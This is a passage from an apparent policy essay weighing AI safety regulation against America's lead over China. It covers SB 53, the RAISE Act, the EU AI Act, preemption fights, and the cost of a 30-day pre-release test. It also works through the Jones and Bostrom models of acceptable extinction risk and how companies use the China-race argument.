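Abiri's best evidence that safety rules need not favor China is that China has such rules too. Since 2023, developers in China have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. Abiri also reports that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once developers knew what paperwork to submit. This suggests that a new review can be slow at first and become much faster with practice. But Chinese officials also dropped a plan for blanket licensing from their 2023 rules, so they seem to worry about delay too.

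His other evidence is weaker:

- British financial firms that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" got authorization 40% faster than usual and found it easier to raise money. But a sandbox gives firms extra help from the regulator, and the regulator chooses who gets in. This is evidence for helpful regulators, not for strict rules.
- IBM cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58% after adopting common standards for recording where data came from. It wasn't complying with a law.
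- In one survey, 57% of institutional investors said clear regulation would do most to help the market grow. They were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

Abiri also cites the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set it deadlines. Money and deadlines can therefore make a regulator faster, but 9.9 months is still longer than most estimates of America's lead in AI. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible review of AI models with drug approval (Settra 2026, in *The Framework Newsletter*). Copying the FDA's timetable would badly hurt America's lead.

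Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. That seems right, but it is weaker than his claim that the trade-off between innovation and regulation is "largely illusory."

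#### Whether getting ahead makes a country safer

On security, Abiri worries about cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, AI that helps small groups make biological weapons in the medium term, and AGI that nobody controls in the long term. He argues that removing rules makes each danger worse and that rivals soon acquire the same abilities because know-how leaks, so a race to the bottom would leave every country less safe.

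American rules don't bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese company publishes a model that can help someone make a weapon, a California law won't stop anyone from downloading it. But American rules can still reduce the danger from American models and delay others from copying them.

Rules could also prevent accidents that happen before a model is released. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI may defeat the suit, but if the allegations are true, a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

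### What environmental rules can teach

Abiri calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence for his view. In 1995 the business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt enough innovation for companies to recover some or all of the cost of complying. The weak form of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that rules encourage innovation in cleaner technology, and the strong form is that regulated companies become more competitive overall.

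Later research supports the weak form much better than the strong one. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and encouraged cleaner technology, but that the benefits of this innovation didn't usually cover what the rules cost companies. A 2018 meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb found mixed effects on competitiveness, with favorable findings more common for whole countries than for individual companies. Abiri overstates this study by citing it as confirmation that environmental rules consistently drive innovation.

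The finding of small effects is still encouraging, because industries often predict that new rules will ruin them. But it applies only partly to AI, for two reasons.

Timing is one reason the evidence from environmental regulation may not apply to AGI. A steel company whose costs rise by 1% can stay in business for decades. But if the first country to build AGI gained a decisive advantage, a small delay could matter far more than a small cost. Someone who doubts that being first would bring such an advantage can rely on the environmental evidence with more confidence.

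Environmental rules can also create demand. California's zero-emission rules required carmakers to sell electric cars or buy credits from companies that did, and Tesla earned a good deal of money selling those credits. A test for dangerous abilities doesn't create a new market in the same way. It would probably encourage people to invent faster and cheaper tests, which fits the weak form of the hypothesis. So the environmental record is a reason to expect the cost of AI safety rules to fall over time, but not to expect the rules to speed developers up.

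### The evidence that rules hold companies back

The Hoover Institution paper by leaders of its Prosperity Program warns that strict rules would drive talent and investment abroad and protect today's largest companies from competition. It compares overregulation with China's resistance to railroads and factories in the nineteenth century, but gives no figures for the cost of AI rules.

Better evidence comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared afterward and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

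Rules that apply only to companies above a certain size can also discourage smaller companies from growing. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French labor laws that become much stricter when a company reaches 50 employees. Companies just below that number were less likely to innovate, and the economists estimated that the laws reduced innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%.

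Small companies suffer most because many compliance costs are fixed. A program that costs $2 million a year would take 40% of revenue at a company earning $5 million, but 0.4% at one earning $500 million. Large companies may welcome such rules. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists several dangers of poor regulation, including entrenched incumbents, companies moving to places with fewer rules, and laws that lock in early assumptions about a new technology.

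These are good reasons to exempt small companies, and recent American laws on frontier AI do so. A size threshold could have the same effect as the French one, but a company with nearly $500 million in revenue is unlikely to stop growing just to avoid publishing a safety plan.

Opponents of regulation often cite Europe's weakness in technology, but it is hard to say how much of that weakness regulation caused. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, on whom Abiri relies, mainly blames fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant before the GDPR took effect, which supports her view. But she accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on small companies.

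### Four laws on frontier AI

California, New York and the European Union have all written rules for the developers of the most capable models. The rules differ mainly in whether they could stop a model's release.

| Law | Who it covers | Main requirements | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in September 2024) | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, and no release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Yes, if a developer couldn't show that the risk was reasonable |
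| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety plan, reports on new models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Only while staff finish the documents |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety plan and incident reports within 72 hours | Only while staff finish the documents |
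| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | All developers offering such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also risk testing, incident reports and security | Somewhat, because testing takes time, but developers don't need approval |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. Because the bill never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have driven developers out of California, as opponents predicted. The audits would have cost little compared with a $100 million training run. Uncertainty would probably have been a greater burden, because engineers can't precisely measure an "unreasonable" risk and a cautious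 lawyer might tell them to wait.

SB 53 kept the transparency requirements but dropped the ban on risky releases. According to Brookings, the full set of duties falls in practice on about five to eight companies. They must publicly explain how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. There seems to be no careful public estimate of compliance costs, but a rough calculation suggests they are small. Ten full-time employees at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for OpenAI or Google.

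Events since January 2026 fit that calculation. The covered companies have kept releasing frontier models, they have invested so heavily that the Bank of England is worried about the borrowing, and the American lead on Artificial Analysis's index widened in the autumn. They might have moved even faster without SB 53, but it would be hard to argue that the law has seriously held them back. One reason is that several of them had already published safety plans voluntarily, which suggests that the law's benefits may also be modest.

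The RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The law has not yet had a chance to affect releases or investment.

The most-quoted estimate of the EU AI Act's cost is from 2021, before the Act had rules for general-purpose models. Castro's think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the draft would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had produced some of the underlying cost figures objected that the think tank had applied them far too broadly. The estimate also mainly covered "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The EU has since agreed to delay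 the requirements for those uses by 16 months, to December 2027, which suggests that its own lawmakers were concerned about the burden.

Investment continued after the EU's rules for general-purpose AI began to apply. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion the following month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the rules, but Meta refused.

American companies have sometimes delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google's Bard chatbot arrived there in July 2023, about two months after it reached most of the world, and in 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could interpret images. These decisions came before the EU's rules for general-purpose AI applied, and privacy law played a large part in both. The delays didn't stop engineers in California from working on the next model, so a rule can keep products from customers without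 affecting which country has the most capable AI.

### The fight over state laws

Companies also complain about following different rules in different states. The complaint has some merit, although the states' frontier AI laws don't contradict each other so far. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York will give them 72 hours, so a company can obey both by reporting within 72 hours. The paperwork will grow as more states act, and Illinois has already passed its own law. Even one definition can be hard to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still haven't agreed on which incidents count.

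Supporters of federal preemption of these laws have usually cited competition with China. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the order's effect depends on whether judges accept the task force's arguments and whether states change their laws to keep the money.

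In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). As of November 29, no court had decided the matter.

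A lawsuit can change a law without a court ruling, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 Act required companies to manage the risk that AI would discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. In May, Colorado replaced the Act with a narrower law that mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in such decisions. The case had little to do with AGI, but lawmakers in other states may remember it when they consider safety laws.

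Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have increasingly included safety rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept outside audits, with civil penalties if they failed, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

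Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower and would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

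Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Democrats will control the House from January, so such a bill has a better chance than another moratorium.

This history shows that objections to having fifty sets of rules have been confused with objections to strict rules. One strict national law should satisfy a company that only wants uniform rules, but not one that wants looser rules. Trahan's proposal would satisfy neither, because states could still set stricter rules than Congress does.

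Having no federal law can also hurt companies. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the government has been acting on frontier developers under powers not designed for AI and without due process. A developer might reasonably prefer a required test with a known deadline to an official who can intervene at any time.

### A 30-day test compared with the lead

Trump's June order makes it possible to put numbers on the delay. The 30 days of government access come before a developer shares a new model with "trusted partners," a small group that gets it early. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days instead of the 90 in the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Suppose that Congress made this voluntary test compulsory. Suppose also that:

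- the test adds its full length to the time before release;
- the developer keeps working on its next model during the test;
- Chinese developers continue at the same speed.

The table shows how much of the American lead the test would use up under three estimates of that lead: Raschka's 93 days, Epoch AI's average of seven months (about 213 days) and CAISI's eight months (about 243 days).

| Length of test | Lead of 93 days | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 8 months |
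|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| 30 days | 32% | 14% | 12% |
| 90 days | 97% | 42% | 37% |

So a 30-day test would shorten the lead noticeably but leave most of it in place, while a 90-day test could use up nearly all of it if the shortest estimate is right. AI ability does not improve very much in 30 days. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points every 30 days, compared with a difference of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

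The loss also happens only once. If every American model comes out 30 days late, the lead is 30 days shorter, but it doesn't keep shrinking with each release. The losses would add up if developers had to stop work during each test. With four releases a year, they would lose 120 days, and a 93-day lead would be gone within the year. Whether developers can keep working during a test therefore matters more than whether it takes 14 days or 30.

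Other assumptions could make the delay longer. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public usually gets a model only after the trusted partners do. If the partners' early access added another 30 days, the total would be 60 days, or 65% of the shortest lead. Some models would also fail the test. If one in ten needed 90 days of repairs, the average delay would rise by nine days, although in those cases the test would have found problems that needed fixing.

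Some assumptions probably overstate the delay. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that companies already test their models before release, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI examine theirs too. If 20 days of a 30-day test overlapped with a company's own work, the test would delay release by only 10 days. Chinese developers also learn from American releases. If half of their progress depended on seeing those models, a 30-day delay would set them back by about 15 days, and the American lead would shrink by only about 15 days.

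Congress could also limit how long testing can delay a release. Under a proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This would protect the US lead well, but if CAISI had too few staff, it would run out of time to test models, which might leave the public unprotected.

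All of these figures are about when customers get a model, and a developer can use a new model for its own research while the government tests it. If self-improving AI decides the race, American laboratories would lose almost no research time to a 30-day wait before release. The wait would also do nothing about a dangerous model already in use inside the laboratory. A rule that covered internal use would address that danger, but it could slow research, so the estimates in the table would not apply to it.

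## How much risk the promised gains would justify

A safety test that delays AGI is worth having if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. To judge that, someone has to compare higher incomes and better medicine with a chance of human extinction. Economists already make smaller comparisons of this kind when they advise governments on road safety or air pollution. They look at what people will give up to avoid a small chance of dying, and infer what a year of life is worth to them.

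The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He wanted to find out which assumptions the decision to stop AI depends on, and did not try to settle whether to stop it.

### Jones's stopping rule

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. A 40-year-old may have 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000. That is now roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year, a ratio Jones calls v.

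Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate of g a year but also has a yearly chance, d, of killing everyone. One more year of AI then brings an expected loss of d × v and a gain of g. (Extinction and growth would both affect everyone in every future year, so the numbers of people and years cancel out.) Society should continue only while v is less than g ÷ d.

Jones assumes that AI raises annual growth to 10%, about five times the normal American rate, and carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss in the first year is 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so it is worth going ahead. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. They should stop when it reaches ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals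 the gain.

How rich they are by then depends on how quickly extra money loses value to them, which economists call the curvature of utility. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, v is 6 + ln c when curvature is 1. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption is about 55 times today's. That takes 40 years at 10% growth a year, and with a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 33%. When curvature is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

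| Curvature | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The acceptable risk depends so heavily on curvature because a curvature above 1 puts a ceiling on well-being. With a curvature of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's and death counts as 0. People today are at 6, and infinite wealth would raise them only to 7, so no amount of money could justify more than a one-in-seven chance of death. With a curvature of 1, there is no ceiling, and even very rich people have a good reason to risk death for more wealth.

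Jones finds the second result unappealing, since it implies that infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, studied a case where the danger grows with the economy. They also found that with a curvature above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. A curvature of 2 or more seems more realistic for people in rich countries, because someone with a comfortable home gains little from a second one.

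The formulas also imply that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra money does more for the poor. If so, AI company executives should be among the people least willing to risk their lives for higher consumption. They continue anyway, which suggests that they think the risk is lower or want something other than consumption.

### Longer lives matter more than higher incomes

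Jones's second model includes medicine. In it, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and the alternative is an economy that grows 2% a year while 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
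| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a utility curvature of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk about sixfold, while replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth adds only about two percentage points. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, so they can be weighed directly against the chance of dying. In Jones's formula, longer lives without faster growth would justify a risk of about 26%.

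Curing disease is therefore a much better argument than raising GDP for asking Americans to accept some danger from AGI. But halving the death rate would be an enormous improvement, doubling life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. Officials also shouldn't count any gains that specialized medical AI could deliver, because people could have those without the extinction risk.

### What experts think the risk is

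Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up," but his conclusion depends on which one is used. At 2%, g ÷ d is 5, which is already below today's v of 6, so society should never start, whatever the curvature. The conclusion also depends on the growth rate. With growth of 5.3% a year, the median AI expert's forecast for a world of very capable AI, even a 1% yearly risk would be too high.

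Expert estimates don't narrow the range enough to settle the matter.

| Who | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median 6% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median 1% |
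| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, with no date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The researchers' figures come from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarizes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the tournament results. The tournament's superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the three individual estimates.

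Estimates of the risk are hard to compare because the questions differ. Some cover only extinction, while others include a future in which people survive but are disempowered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about a list of estimates by well-known people, which range from 10% to 25% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, since researchers' answers to the same question in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%.

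Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk had a median estimate of around 50% before the event, ten times the researchers' median, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports much closer agreement among 241 AI models, most of which gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from what people had written about it.

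The median researcher's estimate of 5% is almost exactly the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model for 10% growth with a curvature of 2. The mean of 16.2% would be far too high for growth alone but acceptable if AI also halved the death rate. The superforecasters' 1% is below every limit in the table. Informed people can therefore use the same model and reach opposite conclusions. This is a problem both for those who want to go ahead and for those who want to stop, because both have to assume how large the risk is.

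### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Society can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

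His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of them.

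These amounts look too high by Jones's own standard. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. At $10 million a life, removing 0.33 percentage points of risk is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model seems to count ten years of spending as one year's.

A more modest version of his argument still holds. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.085 percentage points, or less than one chance in a thousand. Nobody knows whether safety researchers could use $300 billion a year that well. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's budget for fiscal year 2025 was at most six cents per American, so the government could spend many times more before it became hard to judge whether researchers could use the money well enough.

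Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. AI companies are unlikely to spend the right amount themselves, because most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are not their shareholders. Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

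### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

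In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, their death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they can expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

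That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. The table shows the best delay if safety work removes 10% or 50% of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
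| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, since they can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, with the length of the pause depending on how the system does in safety tests. This proposal is much more cautious than a reader might expect from the 97% figure, though it would require companies to hold back a finished product while competitors caught up.

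Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die each year, which would be more than 200 million people. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. The real rate is lower because most people are still fairly young. If we use the real rate and raise it as people now alive get older, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months. A 5% risk would still narrowly favor an immediate launch.

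Waiting would also do less harm if medicine improved without AGI, as Bostrom recognizes. But he also lists ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, less careful countries might continue, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Computing power might also keep growing during the pause, making later progress dangerously sudden.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström interprets Bostrom's paper as mostly supporting a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent." Bostrom writes that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, but a reader could easily remember only the surgery comparison and the 97% figure.

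### The price of a one-year delay

Much of the argument for accepting a high risk depends on comparing AGI now with no AGI ever, but few policies under discussion would permanently prevent AGI. A one-year delay would postpone the gains by a year, and people who lived through the delay would still get them.

If AGI lowered the death rate as much as Bostrom assumes, about 6 million people would die each year instead of about 62 million. A one-year delay would therefore lead to about 56 million more deaths, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Because extinction would kill everyone, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, counting only people now alive.

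Putting a one-year delay into Jones's second model, with a curvature of 2, gives similar or smaller figures.

| What AI would bring | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Risk reduction that repays a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 0.6 percentage points |
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% | 0.7 percentage points |

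The middle column varies about twentyfold, but the last column stays below one percentage point. So someone with very high hopes for AGI could still support a year's delay if it made AGI appreciably safer.

Whether a year's delay for safety work would be justified depends on the starting risk of extinction. If the risk is 5%, the work would have to remove between 4% and 14% of that risk. If it is 1%, the work would have to remove between 20% and 70%, which is a lot to expect from one year. People who think the risk is well below 1% have good reason to oppose a long delay meant to prevent extinction.

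To justify the delay, a compulsory 30-day test would need to reduce extinction risk by much less, between 0.02 and 0.06 percentage points. An even smaller reduction would be enough if the tested model was not the one that would bring the promised gains. Preventing smaller accidents would also count in the test's favor.

In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's paper by adding pauses and ordinary economic growth to the first model. Both additions weakened the case for accepting a high risk. After correcting an error in his code, he also found cases in which pausing before using AI was best.

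These calculations assume that everyone waits, so they don't apply to a pause by America alone while a less careful rival races ahead.

### People who are not yet born

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that this choice settles the answer in advance, because if only people now alive matter, and only AI can save them from aging, they should obviously be willing to gamble a great deal. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view that only people now alive matter, all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

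The critic is right that most people care whether humanity continues. They would think it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive had a long and happy life. But Bostrom is right that voters and governments spend far more on people alive today than on those who might live in a thousand years.

Jones's 2023 paper does count people born later, though it gives less weight to the distant future. With a curvature of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91%. It rises so much because twice as many people are alive at once when people live twice as long, and the model adds up everyone's well-being over an enormous future.

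The 91% figure is a poor guide to policy because it is based on the assumption that people must either take the gamble now or never have longer lives. If they could get the same medicine 50 years later with much less danger, they would lose 50 of the many thousands of years of benefits.

For someone who gives future people equal weight, the main drawback of waiting is that another disaster might end humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure), a one-year delay is justified if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared these two dangers and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. Counting future generations therefore supports a longer wait in many cases, but not an indefinite one.

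Shulman and Thornley warn that voters in a democracy would not accept this reasoning. If trillions of future lives count as much as present ones, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people today. They recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, but an American laboratory that launched a dangerous superintelligence would put 8.3 billion people at risk without theirs. About 96% of them live outside the United States and have no vote on its laws.

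An average across the whole population hides conflicts over how much risk to accept. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young, healthy and comfortable, who can more easily wait. A man of 85 with heart disease might reasonably accept a 20% risk that his granddaughter would reasonably refuse, though he might also refuse it for her sake.

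Supporters of speed can reply that people dying of cancer never agreed to a delay either, and it is true that no policy could have everyone's consent. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and neither Jones nor Bostrom includes that difference in his calculations. Someone who accepts this distinction should want a larger reduction in deaths before agreeing to the gamble.

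Governments impose some risks without asking each person, for example by letting airliners fly over houses. But the risk to any one household is tiny, and residents can sue after a crash or vote for different rules, neither of which would be possible after extinction. The closest substitute for consent would be a public decision made in advance by people who had heard about both the gains and the danger. They could not make that decision if officials discussed only one of them.

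The decision now rests mainly with a few companies. Binder notes that selfish actors should be willing to take even larger gambles than would be rational for humanity, even if they value their own survival. An executive might gain a fortune and a place in history from launching first, but would bear only a tiny part of the loss if everyone died. This is a good reason not to leave the choice to the companies, even if Jones's most permissive assumptions are correct.

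## Who promotes each message, and which messages persuade

The executives who would gain most from building AGI first fund much of the public argument about it, as do foundations worried about its dangers. These funders' interests matter because few voters or legislators can check for themselves what Chinese laboratories are doing or how dangerous a future system would be.

### How companies use the race with China

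*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. Liu's article for Transformer, based on the paper, compares what companies said about China with what they wanted from the government at the time. This evidence can show who used the argument and for what purpose, but not how many people it persuaded.

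The argument about competing with China predates ChatGPT. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind China. Two years earlier, Facebook had hoped to operate in China. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time, and it had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

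Companies have since used China to argue for a wide range of policies.

| Who | What they wanted | What they said about China or the race |
|---|---|---|
| The website stopsb1047.com, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for (2024) | The defeat of California's SB 1047 | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds (2025) | No "patchwork" of state AI laws | Such laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead" |
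| OpenAI (2025) | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | American AI must prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" |
| Nvidia | Weaker export controls | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" |
| Anthropic | Stronger export controls | China could overtake America if it builds powerful AI first |

The American Edge Project made its case in Facebook and television advertisements, and OpenAI in comments on Trump's planned AI Action Plan. Those comments mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. The China argument is reasonable for data centers, since a shortage of computing power could slow American developers. It also has some force for copyright, if Chinese developers train on books without paying for them. But an American company could make the same argument against almost any cost, including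 wages and taxes.

Nvidia and Anthropic both cite US competition with China, but Nvidia argues for selling more chips there and Anthropic argues for restricting sales. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia would gain sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

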